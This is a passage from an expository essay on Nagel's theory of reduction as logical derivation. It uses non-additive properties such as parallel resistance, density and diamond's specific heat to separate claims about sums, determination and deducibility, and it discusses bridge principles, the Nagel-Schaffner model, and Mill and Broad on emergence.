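# Non-Additive Properties and the Idea That Reduction Is Derivation

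## Sums, parts and derivations

In the philosophy of science, reducing one theory to another means accounting for the first in terms of the second, as physicists account for the behaviour of a heated gas in terms of the motion of its molecules. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known analysis of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his view, reducing a theory means deriving its laws logically from those of another, with the help of linking statements where the two vocabularies differ. Some properties of wholes seem to prevent this because they are not the sums of the same properties of the parts, and people have sometimes used the old saying that a whole is more than the sum of its parts to argue against reduction. The saying can mean several things, and the example of a simple electric circuit is enough to distinguish them.

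### Two resistors

The resistance of a component is the voltage across it divided by the current through it, and by Ohm's law this ratio stays the same whatever the voltage. If a 6-ohm resistor and a 3-ohm resistor are joined end to end, in series, they behave like a single 9-ohm resistor. If they are joined side by side, in parallel, so that the current divides between them, they behave like a single 2-ohm resistor. Physicists call the value for the pair its equivalent resistance. OpenStax's university textbook chapter *Resistors in Series and Parallel* explains that this value depends on both the individual resistances and how the resistors are connected.

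The parallel pair's resistance of 2 ohms is not the sum of 6 and 3, and is less than either, but it follows from elementary physics. Let V be the voltage across the pair, which is also the voltage across each resistor, and let I be the current entering the pair.

1. By Ohm's law, the 6-ohm resistor carries a current of V/6 and the 3-ohm resistor a current of V/3.
2. By conservation of charge, the current that enters equals the total in the two branches: I = V/6 + V/3 = V/2.
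3. The equivalent resistance is V divided by I, which is 2 ohms.

For any two resistances R₁ and R₂ in parallel, the same steps give R = R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂). R is always less than either resistance, because a second path lets more current through at the same voltage.

The 9 ohms of the series pair also need a derivation. In series, the same current I passes through both resistors, so the voltage drops across them are 6I and 3I. Conservation of energy requires the drops to add up to the voltage of the source, so V = 9I. The addition rule for series circuits and the less familiar formula for parallel circuits both follow from the laws, so addition is not a default from which the parallel circuit departs.

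### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A person who denies that some whole is the sum of its parts may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The whole's value of a property is not the sum of the parts' values.
2. The parts' own properties, even together with their arrangement, do not fix the whole's value.
3. The whole's value does not follow from a theory of the parts.

Arithmetic settles (1). Claim (2) is about what depends on what in the world, whether or not anyone knows it, while (3) is about what people can prove from a particular theory.

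The parallel pair makes (1) true and the other two false. Any 6-ohm resistor in parallel with any 3-ohm resistor gives 2 ohms, so pairs with the same parts and wiring cannot differ in resistance, and deriving that value took three lines. A property can therefore fail to be a sum even though the parts fix it completely and it can be derived from a theory of the parts. Some other property might be both non-additive and underivable, but showing that would take a separate argument.

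The phrase about arrangement in (2) is needed because the resistances alone do not fix the value of the pair. The same two resistors make 9 ohms in series and 2 in parallel. Without the phrase, (2) would be true of nearly every machine and therefore uninformative, since a heap of clock parts, for example, does not tell the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* describes the opposite problem. If every relation among the parts may count as arrangement, then so may the relation that holds exactly when the parts compose this whole with all its properties, and (2) becomes trivially false of everything. The entry therefore admits only properties and relations that the parts have in themselves, regardless of what follows for the wholes they might compose. It concedes that nobody has made this restriction fully precise. For a circuit, the intention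 is clear enough, since a list of which terminal touches which describes the arrangement, while "so placed as to have a resistance of 2 ohms" does not.

The parts of a whole and their arrangement can also fix a value that a given theory is too weak to derive. A student who knows Ohm's law but has never heard of the conservation of charge can work out the current in each branch. However, the student cannot relate these currents to the one in the wire that feeds both branches, and so cannot derive the combined resistance of 2 ohms. The resistors and their wiring still fix that value, but the student lacks a premise needed to derive it. A failure to derive a value may therefore be due to a gap in the theory one starts from. But if a true theory, applied to the parts and their arrangement, does entail the value for the whole, then two wholes alike in those respects cannot differ in that value.

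A property can be additive even if nobody has derived it. Perry (2023), in *Explanatory Problems for Mass Additivity and Dynamics*, gives the example of a 98-kilogram pumpkin in a 21-kilogram wheelbarrow, which together have a mass of 119 kilograms. Everyone accepts the sum, but philosophers can disagree about whether the rule behind it is a basic principle or a consequence of the laws by which massive bodies move. Perry argues against treating the rule as independent of those laws. If it were independent, a theory that contained only the laws of motion for the particles would not yield the mass of the loaded wheelbarrow, even though that mass is simply a sum. So neither (1) nor (3) implies the other.

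### Additive properties and composition laws

An *additive property* is one whose value for a whole is the sum of its values for the parts. Chemists and electrical engineers call much the same thing an extensive quantity. IUPAC's *extensive quantity* (2025), an entry in the chemists' standard compendium of terms, defines it as a physical quantity "whose magnitude is additive for subsystems". Electropedia's *extensive quantity* (2010), from the electrical engineers' vocabulary, is similar and lists resistance as an example, along with mass and electric charge. Nagel also included electrical resistances among the quantities for which science has a well-defined addition. Both are right only about resistors in series, because resistances in parallel don't add. Whether a quantity is additive can therefore depend on how the parts are combined. Capacitors, which store charge, follow the opposite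 rule, so two of 6 and 3 microfarads come to 9 in parallel and 2 in series.

Whether a property adds depends on the quantity chosen as well as the wiring. Conductance, the reciprocal of resistance, measures how readily a component lets current through. The two resistors have conductances of 1/6 and 1/3 of a siemens, and in parallel these add up to 1/2, which is the conductance of a 2-ohm resistor. In series the conductances do not add, and the pair has a conductance of 1/9 of a siemens. In *Addition Laws in Introductory Physics*, Efthimiou and Llewellyn (2001) proposed teaching circuits and several other topics using quantities chosen so that the formulas are always simple sums. Switching from resistance to conductance does not change the circuit, the laws or the possibility of deriving the result, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a failure of addition alone.

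A *composition law* is a rule that gives the value of a whole's property from facts about its parts and their arrangement. Addition is one composition law, and the formula for parallel resistors is another. The facts about the parts need not all concern the same property. For example, the density of a whole is its total mass divided by its total volume, so calculating it from the densities of the parts also requires their volumes. Gluing a 2-litre block with a density of 3 kilograms per litre to a 1-litre block with a density of 9 kilograms per litre produces an object with a mass of 15 kilograms and a volume of 3 litres, so its density is 5 kilograms per litre.

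Density also shows that "not additive" is ambiguous. It can mean that the parts' values add up to something other than the whole's value, or that the parts' values have no meaningful sum. Parallel resistors fit the first meaning, because people do use the sum, 9 ohms, as the resistance of the series connection, and the parallel pair has a different resistance. For density, no such sum is used in practice. Nagel concluded that it makes no sense to say either that the density of a body is the sum of the densities of its parts or that it is not, because neither rule nor habit has given the word "sum" a use in that context. That may be too strict, since anyone can add 3 and 9 and observe that the glued block does not have a density of 12. But the figure of 12 is no use for describing the block, and a physicist would learn nothing from hearing that its density "exceeds" or "falls short of" the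 sum of its parts' densities. Under either meaning, a property that is not additive may still have a perfectly good composition law.

### The core deducibility theory

In logic, a derivation is a series of valid steps from premises to a conclusion, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. A *reductive explanation* accounts for a fact about a whole by facts about its parts, or for a law of one theory by the laws of a more basic theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* notes that "reduce" comes from the Latin for "bring back". Most philosophers who defend reductions do not mean to deny that what they reduce is real. In Nagel's example, physiologists who discover the detailed bodily conditions under which headaches occur can explain headaches without denying that people have them.

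The simplest account of how the two notions fit together is what McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, calls the *core deducibility theory*. It divides an explanation into the explanans, the statements that explain, and the explanandum, the statement to be explained. According to the theory, a reductive explanation succeeds if and only if the explanandum follows logically from the explanans together with definitions of the explanandum's terms. These definitions must be analytic, meaning they state what the words mean and add no new fact about the world.

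The parallel circuit fits this pattern closely. The explanandum is that the pair has an equivalent resistance of 2 ohms. The explanans consists of Ohm's law, the conservation of charge, the values of the two resistors and a description of the wiring, including the fact that each resistor has the full voltage across it. The last step uses the definition of a pair's equivalent resistance as the voltage across it divided by the current into it. That quantity does not appear in Ohm's law for the separate resistors, and without the definition the derivation would stop at I = V/2.

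Derivation attracted philosophers of science because it shows that a result must hold if the premises do. Anyone who accepts the premises about the circuit but denies that the resistance is 2 ohms contradicts themselves, and if a meter shows another value, at least one premise is false. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made this the basis of a general theory, in which scientists explain an event or a regularity by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes Hempel's claim that such an argument gives understanding because it shows that the phenomenon "was to be expected". Deduction also appealed to Hempel and other empiricists because they were unwilling to take causation as an unexplained starting point, and logic had given them a fairly clear idea of what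 a valid argument is. They also hoped that reduction would unify science. In its account of Nagel's model, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism* explains that once the laws of one science follow from those of another, a single set of basic principles accounts for the truths of both.

The "if and only if" in the core theory makes it a strong claim, and both halves can be challenged. Under the "if" half, a derivation is enough for a successful reduction, but derivations can run in the wrong direction. From the 2 ohms of the pair and the 6 ohms of one resistor, the same laws yield 3 ohms for the other, since 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. An engineer might find an unknown resistance this way, but nobody would say the calculation explains why the resistor has that resistance. A defender can fairly answer that this argument goes from the whole to a part and so was never a candidate for a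 reductive explanation, but that answer relies on a sense of direction that logic alone does not supply.

Non-additive properties seem to threaten the "only if" half, which implies that a reductive explanation cannot succeed without a derivation, however much scientists know about the parts. McQueen notes that later deducibility theories qualify the core theory in various ways but keep deduction at the centre. A property of a whole that could not be derived from a theory of the parts would therefore be a problem for them too. The resistors' combined resistance can be derived, but physics has less straightforward examples, such as the mass of a body in special relativity, which is not the sum of the masses of its particles. Philosophers and scientists have proposed others from chemistry, biology and economics. The question is whether any of these cases counts against the view that reducing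 a theory means deriving its laws from those of another theory, and, if one seems to, which of the three claims it supports.

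## Nagel's account of reduction and the cases he set aside

In chapter 11 of *The Structure of Science*, Nagel defined reduction as the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually one devised for a different subject. He called the explaining theory the primary science and the explained one the secondary science. Much of his purpose was to clear up confusion about what the success or failure of a reduction shows. Nineteenth-century physicists had derived laws of heat from the mechanics of molecules, and some people took this to prove that the qualities of everyday things are not quite real. When mechanics failed to account for electromagnetism, others saw evidence for separate levels of being. Nagel thought both conclusions dubious because the people who drew them had paid little attention to what a successful reduction requires.

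### Deriving the gas law

His main example is the Boyle-Charles law, pV = kT. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, the pressure p times the volume V equals the absolute temperature T times k, a constant for that amount of gas. The law belongs to thermodynamics, the science of heat, and one can state and test it without mentioning molecules.

The primary science is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a large number of tiny, perfectly elastic spheres that obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they collide. Nobody can follow each molecule, so the theory also needs a statistical assumption. Nagel's version is that a molecule is equally likely to be in any small region of the container, with a velocity in any small range, subject to limits such as the total energy of the gas. He left out most of the algebra, but Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner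 Model of Reduction*, gives more of it. For a rectangular box the steps are as follows:

1. A molecule of mass m that hits an end wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so it transfers a momentum of 2mvₓ to the wall. In a box of length L it returns to that wall after a time of 2L/vₓ, so its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L.
2. Pressure is force divided by area, and the area of the wall times the length of the box is the volume. For N molecules, pV therefore equals Nm times the average of vₓ².
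3. The molecules have no preferred direction, so the average of vₓ² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's full speed. This makes pV equal to Nm/3 times the average of v².
4. A molecule's kinetic energy is mv²/2. If E is the kinetic energy of all N molecules together, then pV = 2E/3.

Nagel described E as the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, but the equation needs the total, which is the mean times the number of molecules. The two are proportional for a fixed amount of gas, so the difference doesn't affect his argument. In a litre of gas at atmospheric pressure, the total is about 150 joules.

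The derivation so far does not mention temperature, but pV = 2E/3 resembles the gas law, pV = kT, closely enough to suggest the next step. Nagel added the postulate that 2E/3 = kT, which makes the absolute temperature of the gas proportional to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Substituting kT for 2E/3 gives pV = kT. The gas law therefore follows logically from Newton's mechanics, the hypothesis about molecules, the statistical assumption and the postulate.

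### Connectability and derivability

The postulate was necessary because the conclusion of a valid derivation generally cannot contain a term that the premises lack. Logic allows some exceptions. For example, from "the gas consists of molecules" one may infer "the gas consists of molecules or its temperature is 20 degrees". Nagel replied that the gas law could not be derived this way, because the added words are arbitrary, and a method that produced the law would produce its denial just as easily.

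He therefore laid down two formal conditions for reducing a science whose laws contain a term that the primary science lacks:

- *Connectability*: some assumption must link what the missing term stands for to things that the primary science's theoretical terms already describe.
- *Derivability*: with the help of such assumptions, all the laws of the secondary science, including those that contain the missing term, must follow logically from the primary science.

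Connectability alone is not enough for reduction. Suppose mechanics had made pV proportional to E² instead of E. Temperature could still be proportional to molecular energy, but pV would then vary with the square of the temperature, and the gas law would not follow. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had pointed out a way around such failures. If the link holds in both directions, one can translate any law about temperature into a statement about molecular energy and add that statement to the primary science. Nagel accepted the logic but observed that the added statement might contribute almost nothing to the theory's explanatory power.

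Nagel also asked whether the postulate is true because of what its words mean, is a convention, or is a factual hypothesis. He ruled out the first because people who say that their milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules, and most know nothing about them. He declined to choose between the other two because the answer depends on how a physicist sets out the theory. If the postulate is the only link between the kinetic theory and anything measurable, no experiment can test it and it works as a convention. If the physicist can also calculate the molecules' energy from, say, the viscosity of the gas, the postulate is a hypothesis that might turn out to be false. Calculating the energy from pressure and volume would not give an independent test, because 2E/3 = pV and checking the postulate that way would amount to checking the gas law itself.

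Nagel dismissed as "double talk" the objection that the derivation needs only a definition because physicists now define temperature as molecular energy. Under the new definition, the derived sentence looks like the gas law but is about something other than what thermometers measured when scientists established the law. As Anderson points out in *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of teaching slides on the chapter, someone who redefines "temperature" still has to show that the old and new senses apply to the same things.

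Nagel's best-known example therefore does not fit the core deducibility theory, which allows only definitions as extra premises. The temperature postulate is a bridge principle, and McQueen describes bridge principles as a special qualification that Nagel introduced for cases where the reduced theory uses terms that the reducing theory lacks.

Nagel also did not think that derivation alone made a reduction worthwhile. Van Riel (2010), in *Nagelian Reduction Beyond the Nagel-Model*, notes that on the formal conditions alone every theory would reduce to itself, and also to any inconsistent theory, since everything follows from a contradiction. Nagel added that the premises must have empirical support and that the reduction should bring together laws that had seemed unrelated. He wrote that if the Boyle-Charles law were the only law physicists could derive from the kinetic theory, few of them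 would count it as weighty evidence for the theory, and the temperature postulate would look ad hoc. But the theory also connected the gas laws with one another and with laws about liquids and solids. Nagel's added conditions, which are not logical ones, partly answer the worry that a derivation can be valid without explaining anything.

### Reductions without a gap in vocabulary

Nagel called reductions like that of the gas law *heterogeneous*. In a *homogeneous* reduction, the primary science also uses every descriptive term in the laws of the secondary science, with approximately the same meaning. Descriptive terms stand for things in the world, unlike the terms of logic and mathematics. Because a homogeneous reduction has no new descriptive terms to connect, derivability is the only formal condition left.

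Nagel gave two examples, on pages 338 and 339. In the first, physicists developed mechanics for point masses, which are bodies whose size is negligible compared with the distances between them, and later extended it to rigid bodies and to bodies that bend or stretch. Rigid bodies can rotate, unlike point masses, but the motion of both is only a change of position. Nagel wrote that reductions of this kind usually raise "no serious questions" about what they have achieved. His other example is Galileo's work on falling bodies, which was a separate subject from the motions of the planets until Newton brought both under one theory. Every concept needed to describe a stone's fall is also needed to describe a planet's orbit, so the reduction creates "no special logical puzzles", although Nagel granted that it had changed people's whole outlook on the world.

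After these two examples, Nagel gave homogeneous reductions no further attention because people commonly accept them as part of the normal development of a science, and they lead to few misconceptions about what a theory achieves. This was a sensible choice for a chapter directed against misconceptions, but it does not show that the derivations in this class always succeed. Nagel also regarded homogeneous reductions as a special case of heterogeneous ones, so he may have expected an account of the harder class to cover the easier one. Later philosophers mostly followed him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this half of his model has received little discussion.

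The neglect matters here because arguments about non-additive properties usually concern a property that the whole shares with its parts. The word "resistance" applies to a pair of resistors and to each resistor in it, and "mass" applies to a body and to its particles. McQueen therefore classes the derivation of a body's mass from Newton's laws for particles as homogeneous. He suggests two replies to the objection that a theory of particles lacks the term "composite". The principle that particles compose larger things could be a truth knowable without experience, or it could be part of the theory of particles from the start. Temperature is different because Nagel's physicists say that a single molecule has none, so the parts have no temperatures to add up.

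Nagel's example of rigid bodies is also less simple than he made it sound. Take two 1-kilogram weights joined by a rod of negligible mass. The object's moment of inertia about its midpoint, which measures how strongly it resists a change in its rotation, is 2 kilogram metres squared if the rod is 2 metres long, but only 0.5 if the rod is 1 metre long. This need not create a gap in vocabulary, since physicists can define moment of inertia by multiplying each mass by the square of its distance from the axis and adding the results. But anyone who applies Newton's laws to the whole object has to show how its mass and motion depend on those of its particles, and pointing out that both kinds of motion are changes of position does not show this. Nagel discussed wholes and sums separately, in connection with emergence.

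### Why Galileo's law does not follow exactly

Even Nagel's standard example of a homogeneous reduction is not an exact derivation. Under Galileo's law, a body falling freely near the Earth's surface has a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, its acceleration is GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance from the Earth's centre, so the acceleration increases as the body falls. The Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres, so gravity at a height of 1 kilometre is (6371/6372)² times as strong as on the ground, or about 0.03% weaker. Without air resistance, a stone dropped from that height would take about 14.3 seconds to land, and the weaker gravity adds only about two thousandths of a second to the fall.

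The difference is tiny, but an acceleration that varies with height at all is not constant, so Newton's theory, applied to the Earth, entails that Galileo's law is false. If reduction requires strictly deriving the law as Galileo stated it, this reduction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* reports that Lawrence Sklar made this point in 1967 and concluded that genuine homogeneous reductions are rare in the history of science. Other critics, notably Paul Feyerabend, argued that in such cases scientists replace the old law rather than reduce it.

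Van Riel draws attention to a passage on page 360 of Nagel's own book that requires the reducing theory to yield results that "augment or correct" the accepted laws of the secondary science. This requirement is hard to combine with strict deduction, because a law that needs correcting cannot follow from true premises.

Nagel replied to the critics in *Issues in the Logic of Reductive Explanations* (1979; first published in 1970 and also in Bedau's anthology *Emergence*). He conceded that Newton's theory and Galileo's law are strictly inconsistent, and proposed that in a homogeneous reduction the reduced laws are either derivable from the premises or good approximations to laws that are. He argued that a comprehensive theory is supposed to specify the conditions under which an older regularity holds and indicate how to modify it elsewhere.

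Nagel also argued that physicists routinely approximate when they derive laws. In the usual formula, the period of a pendulum is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its length to the acceleration due to gravity. To derive this, physicists treat all the weight as concentrated in the bob, take gravity to be the same throughout the swing, and replace the sine of the angle of swing with the angle itself. For a pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side, the angle in radians is about 0.5% larger than its sine, and the true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives. Nagel had no statistics, but he thought that few derivations in modern mathematical physics avoid such approximations. A critic who disqualifies the reduction of Galileo's law for being approximate would have to disqualify most of those derivations too.

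Another difficulty is Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its mean distance from the Sun is the same for every planet. On Newton's theory this ratio also depends slightly on the planet's mass. For Jupiter, which has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, the ratio is about 0.1% lower than for a very light planet. The derived law therefore contains a concept, mass, that Kepler's law lacks. Nagel treats this as a gain in knowledge, since Newton had identified a cause unknown to Kepler, and denies that the added concept makes the two laws radically different in meaning.

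This is a good defence of the particular cases, because Newton's theory gives the size of each error as well as the approximate law. But it changes the account, since being close to a derivable law is different from being derivable, and Nagel did not say how close a law must be. Galileo's law is very accurate for a stone dropped from a tower but badly wrong at a height equal to the Earth's radius, where gravity is only a quarter as strong as at the surface. Any claim that the law follows approximately must therefore specify a range of heights.

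### Successor theories and theories at different levels

Newton's theory superseded Galileo's law, which physicists now use only as a convenient approximation. Thermodynamics is still in use alongside statistical mechanics, the general theory of large numbers of molecules, which includes the kinetic theory. In the 1970s the philosopher Thomas Nickles distinguished two relations that people had been calling reduction. One holds between an earlier theory and its successor, and the other between a higher-level theory and a lower-level theory that accounts for it. Physicists usually mean the first, and they describe it in the opposite direction from philosophers. They say the newer theory "reduces to" the older one in a limit, as Newton's formula for falling bodies does when the height of the fall becomes negligible compared with the Earth's radius.

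Philosophers now call the reduction of an earlier theory to its successor *diachronic*. A *synchronic* reduction relates two theories that apply to the same things, or largely the same things, and are both valid to some extent at the same time. This distinction is independent of the one between homogeneous and heterogeneous reductions. McQueen points out that Nagel illustrated homogeneous reduction with diachronic cases, the laws of Galileo and Kepler, whereas deriving a body's mass from the laws for its particles is homogeneous and synchronic. Deriving the combined resistance of two resistors is also homogeneous and synchronic, since the theory of single resistors has not superseded the theory of pairs.

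A mismatch between the derived law and the original is easier to excuse in a diachronic reduction, because we expect a successor theory to correct its predecessor. But synchronic reductions can be inexact too. In classical thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, whereas in statistical mechanics a decrease is possible, though overwhelmingly improbable for any system of ordinary size. An account of reduction must therefore allow for some approximation even when scientists keep both theories.

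### The generalised Nagel-Schaffner model

Kenneth Schaffner made that room in 1967. In the summary given by Votsis and Schurz, his main innovation was that scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, one that is strongly analogous to the original. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, developed this idea into what they call the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model. Against a widespread opinion that Nagel's approach was obsolete, they argued that it is the right analysis of how one theory reduces to another. The model has a fixed sequence of stages, shown here for the gas law and for Galileo's law:

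| Stage | Gas law | Falling bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Base theory | Newton's mechanics applied to molecules | Newton's laws of motion and gravitation |
| Simplifying assumptions | Molecules are tiny and elastic and have no preferred direction | The Earth is a sphere and there is no air resistance |
| Derived result | pV = 2E/3 | Acceleration is GM/r² |
| Bridge principle | 2E/3 = kT | None needed |
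| Close analogue | pV = kT | Acceleration is GM/r², which is almost constant near the ground |
| Target law | pV = kT | Acceleration is constant |

For the gas law, the close analogue and the target are the same equation, so the derivation is complete once the bridge principle is added. For falling bodies, the analogue differs from the target, and someone still has to show that the two laws are close enough.

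Tešić sets out the restrictions that stop the model from being too permissive. The target law must not follow from the simplifying assumptions alone, since the base theory would then contribute nothing to the derivation, and the assumptions must use concepts that belong to the base theory. A close analogue must share all the essential terms of the target law and fit the observations at least as well as that law does. Newton's formula for falling bodies easily meets this last condition because it is more accurate than Galileo's law.

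Whether Kepler's third law meets the condition on terms depends on how one reads the condition. Newton's version contains all of Kepler's terms but adds the masses of the planets, which is acceptable if the analogue may contain extra terms. In McQueen's wording, however, the analogue must use the same conceptual machinery as the target, so a strict reader could object to the masses. Defenders of the model offer no general measure of closeness beyond the two conditions and leave the rest to case-by-case judgment. The two conditions are more informative than Nagel's phrase "good approximations", but they still do not make closeness a matter of logic.

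The model also differs from Nagel's account in its purpose. Nagel began by defining reduction as a kind of explanation. Tešić reports that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues regard explanation as welcome but not essential, and give consistency and shared evidence as the main aims. If scientists can derive a close analogue of thermodynamics from statistical mechanics, then observations that support either theory also support the other. A bridge principle can serve these aims by stating a reliable correlation, even if temperature and molecular energy are not the same thing. A reduction may also be partial, covering only some of the target theory's laws. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) later revised the account in a doctoral thesis, applied the revised version to two recent derivations of the second law of thermodynamics, the law about entropy, and concluded that both are only partially successful. The ease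 with which the gas law can be derived is therefore not typical even of thermodynamics.

A homogeneous reduction uses no bridge principles, so its success depends on whether the derivation is valid and whether its result is close enough to the target law. McQueen argues that existing explanations of why masses add up in Newtonian mechanics each meet only one of these requirements.

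## What it means for a whole to be the sum of its parts

Long before Nagel, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), asked when people can predict the joint effect of two causes from what each does alone. In mechanics they can. If one force drives a body north while another drives it east, the body travels as far in each direction as that force alone would have carried it. Mill called this principle the composition of causes and applied it wherever the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. It also applies to causes that cancel out. When a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same, but the stream still brings in as much water as it would without the drain.

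Mill thought that chemical combination breaks this principle. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and adding the taste of lead to that of acetic acid does not give the taste of sugar of lead, the compound they form. He used the term *heteropathic* for laws that begin to hold only when substances combine. These laws replace some, but not all, of the laws that held for the separate substances, since the weight of a compound is still the sum of the weights of its elements.

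According to Mill, this difference explained why mechanics was a deductive science and chemistry was not. He was certain that the actions of a compound would never be the sum of the actions of its elements, but he hoped chemists would find some constant relation between the two, which would let them predict a new compound before making it. John Dalton's law of definite proportions, under which elements combine in fixed ratios by weight, already did this for quantities. Mill therefore expected chemistry to become deductive despite the failure of addition, with premises that included the laws of the elements and further laws about how compounds depend on them.

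### Water and silver chloride

C. D. Broad (1925) made a stronger claim about deduction in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. On what he called the theory of emergence, nobody could deduce the characteristic behaviour of certain wholes, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how their parts are arranged and how those parts behave in isolation or in other combinations. In one of his examples, water, nothing that chemists knew about oxygen, alone or in compounds without hydrogen, gave them any reason to expect it to combine with hydrogen at all. Broad did not claim that his case was conclusive, and he qualified his examples with "so far as we know".

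Broad accepted that the parts of a whole and their arrangement alone fix its properties. He wrote that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, in the sense that every whole with those elements in those proportions and relations has these properties, and nothing else has them. He denied only that the properties of a whole follow from a theory of its parts.

Broad's argument also applied to addition, as well as to other rules of combination. If two taps each deliver a known volume of water per minute when running alone, it does not follow logically that together they will deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, each may deliver less, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the volume of the water changes when it mixes. Similarly, the rule for combining two forces does not follow from the law of each force, and physicists had to discover it by experiment. To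 explain any whole from its parts, people therefore need to know both how the parts behave separately and how those behaviours combine. Broad called the rule for combining them a law of composition. In mechanics this law is so familiar that people forget they are using it, and he described it as a "suppressed premise".

For Broad, a clock differs from silver chloride in how general its law of composition is. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from a description of its construction and from laws about springs and wheels learned elsewhere. But Broad thought the law for silver chloride was "unique and ultimate", meaning that it was not an instance of a general law about all compounds and did not follow from one law about silver compounds and another about chlorine compounds. Chemists could discover it only by studying silver chloride. Even a "mathematical archangel",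 who could see atoms and do any calculation, would have to observe a sample to learn the law.

### Emergence relative to a theory

Nagel's reply in *The Structure of Science* has four steps:

1. Only statements follow from statements, so nobody can deduce one property from another. Nor can anyone inspect hydrogen atoms and read off what their "nature" implies. To describe their nature is to put forward a theory about them.
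2. A statement about a whole follows from statements about its parts only if the premises include a suitable theory of the parts. As with temperature in the gas law, the premises must also contain the conclusion's descriptive terms, so "water is translucent" does not follow from premises that never mention water or translucency.
3. Theories of the parts change. Dalton's atomic theory could not account for valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, whereas later theories of the atom could.
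4. A property is therefore emergent only relative to a theory, because it may be impossible to derive from one theory of the parts and possible to derive from another.

Nagel conceded a good deal to the emergentists. The psychologist William McDougall had argued that chemists who failed to predict the properties of water simply did not know the nature of hydrogen and oxygen. Nagel disagreed, because whether a statement follows from given premises is a question of logic, and finding better premises does not change the answer. But he thought that emergence in this sense was common. Mechanics explains the movement of a clock's hands but not changes in its temperature, so the clock's temperature is an emergent property relative to mechanics.

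Whether a property is emergent can depend on the theory used to explain it. Diamond's specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree, is emergent relative to classical kinetic theory but not relative to quantum theory. Nagel noted that nineteenth-century kinetic theory explained certain relations between the specific heats of gases but failed for solids, and that quantum theory succeeds for both. In the classical theory, every vibrating atom in a solid has the same average energy at a given temperature, so every solid element should need about 25 joules per mole for each degree. At room temperature, copper comes close to this figure, but diamond needs only about 6 joules. In 1907 Albert Einstein explained diamond's low value by assuming that atomic vibrations take up energy only in fixed steps. The steps for diamond are so large that most of its vibrations take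 up no energy at room temperature.

The point about vocabulary in step 2 is weaker against Broad than it looks, because any theory of atoms can include the terms "mass" and "volume" and so can describe the density of water. Broad's claim was that even such a property might not follow from the general laws. Missing vocabulary matters more for his other example, the smell of ammonia. He argued that even if all of chemistry were deducible, the archangel could predict ammonia's effect on the lining of the nose but not that it would smell, or what the smell would be like. Nagel called this a truism, since even archangels have to obey logic and no premise about atoms mentions smells. They agreed that the deduction needs an extra law, which Broad regarded as one of the ultimate facts about the world and Nagel treated like the postulate that links temperature to molecular energy.

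### Several meanings of "sum"

The slogan that a whole is more than the sum of its parts has no definite meaning until someone defines "sum", and Nagel found that scientists and philosophers use the word in several ways. Lengths and electric charges have *scalar* sums, found by ordinary addition. Velocities and forces have *vector* sums, which also depend on direction, so velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles add up to 5 miles an hour.

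Bertrand Russell objected that a vector sum is not really a sum, because the combined force does not contain the separate forces as parts, and Broad agreed. Nagel answered that this shows only that forces do not have parts in the way that lengths do. He held that, in the abstract, the sum of a set of items is whatever item is uniquely determined by some mathematical function of the set, and that scientists may choose a simple function or a complicated one. He said the same about special relativity, in which two velocities of half the speed of light in the same direction combine to make 0.8 of it. This is a very broad use of the word "sum", since by the same reasoning 2 ohms is the sum of 6 and 3 ohms in parallel.

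People who say that a melody is more than the sum of its notes seem to mean something else. If the sum is the *unordered collection* of notes, the claim is true but trivial, since nobody thinks the notes of "Auld Lang Syne" would make the tune in any order. The psychologist Max Wertheimer, a founder of the Gestalt school, which studied how people perceive patterns as wholes, made the stronger claim that the note B leading up to C is radically different from B as the keynote. Nagel replied that the comparison makes sense only if "B" refers to the same tone both times, in which case one can identify the tone apart from its place in the melody.

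Nagel proposed a definition for machines, chemical compounds and other systems whose parts affect one another. Suppose a theory already explains how certain things behave in some arrangements, and the same things now form a new arrangement with its own laws of behaviour. The behaviour of the new system is the "sum" of the behaviours of its parts if and only if those laws follow from the theory together with a description of the new arrangement. By this definition, the specific heat of diamond is a sum relative to quantum theory but not relative to the classical theory.

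Nagel suggested that Mill meant this when he denied that the actions of a compound are sums. The suggestion does not fit Mill's text, because in the same sentence Mill hoped for a law that would make compounds predictable. If chemists found such a law and added it to their theory of the elements, the actions of a compound would be sums by Nagel's definition, which Mill said they would never be.

### The charged ellipsoid

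Nagel tested his proposal on an example that Wolfgang Köhler, another Gestalt psychologist, had used to show that physics too has wholes that are not sums. An electric charge placed on an insulated metal ellipsoid, shaped like a rugby ball, spreads over the surface and becomes densest where the surface curves most. Nobody can build up this pattern region by region, because charge placed at one end does not stay there. Removing some of the charge from one spot also changes the density everywhere else. Köhler accepted that the total charge is a sum, but argued that it is wrong to describe the pattern as this much charge here "and" that much there, since each density depends on all the others.

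The pattern nevertheless follows from the laws for charged particles:

1. Charges of the same sign repel each other with a force that decreases with the square of the distance (Coulomb's law), and in a metal they are free to move.
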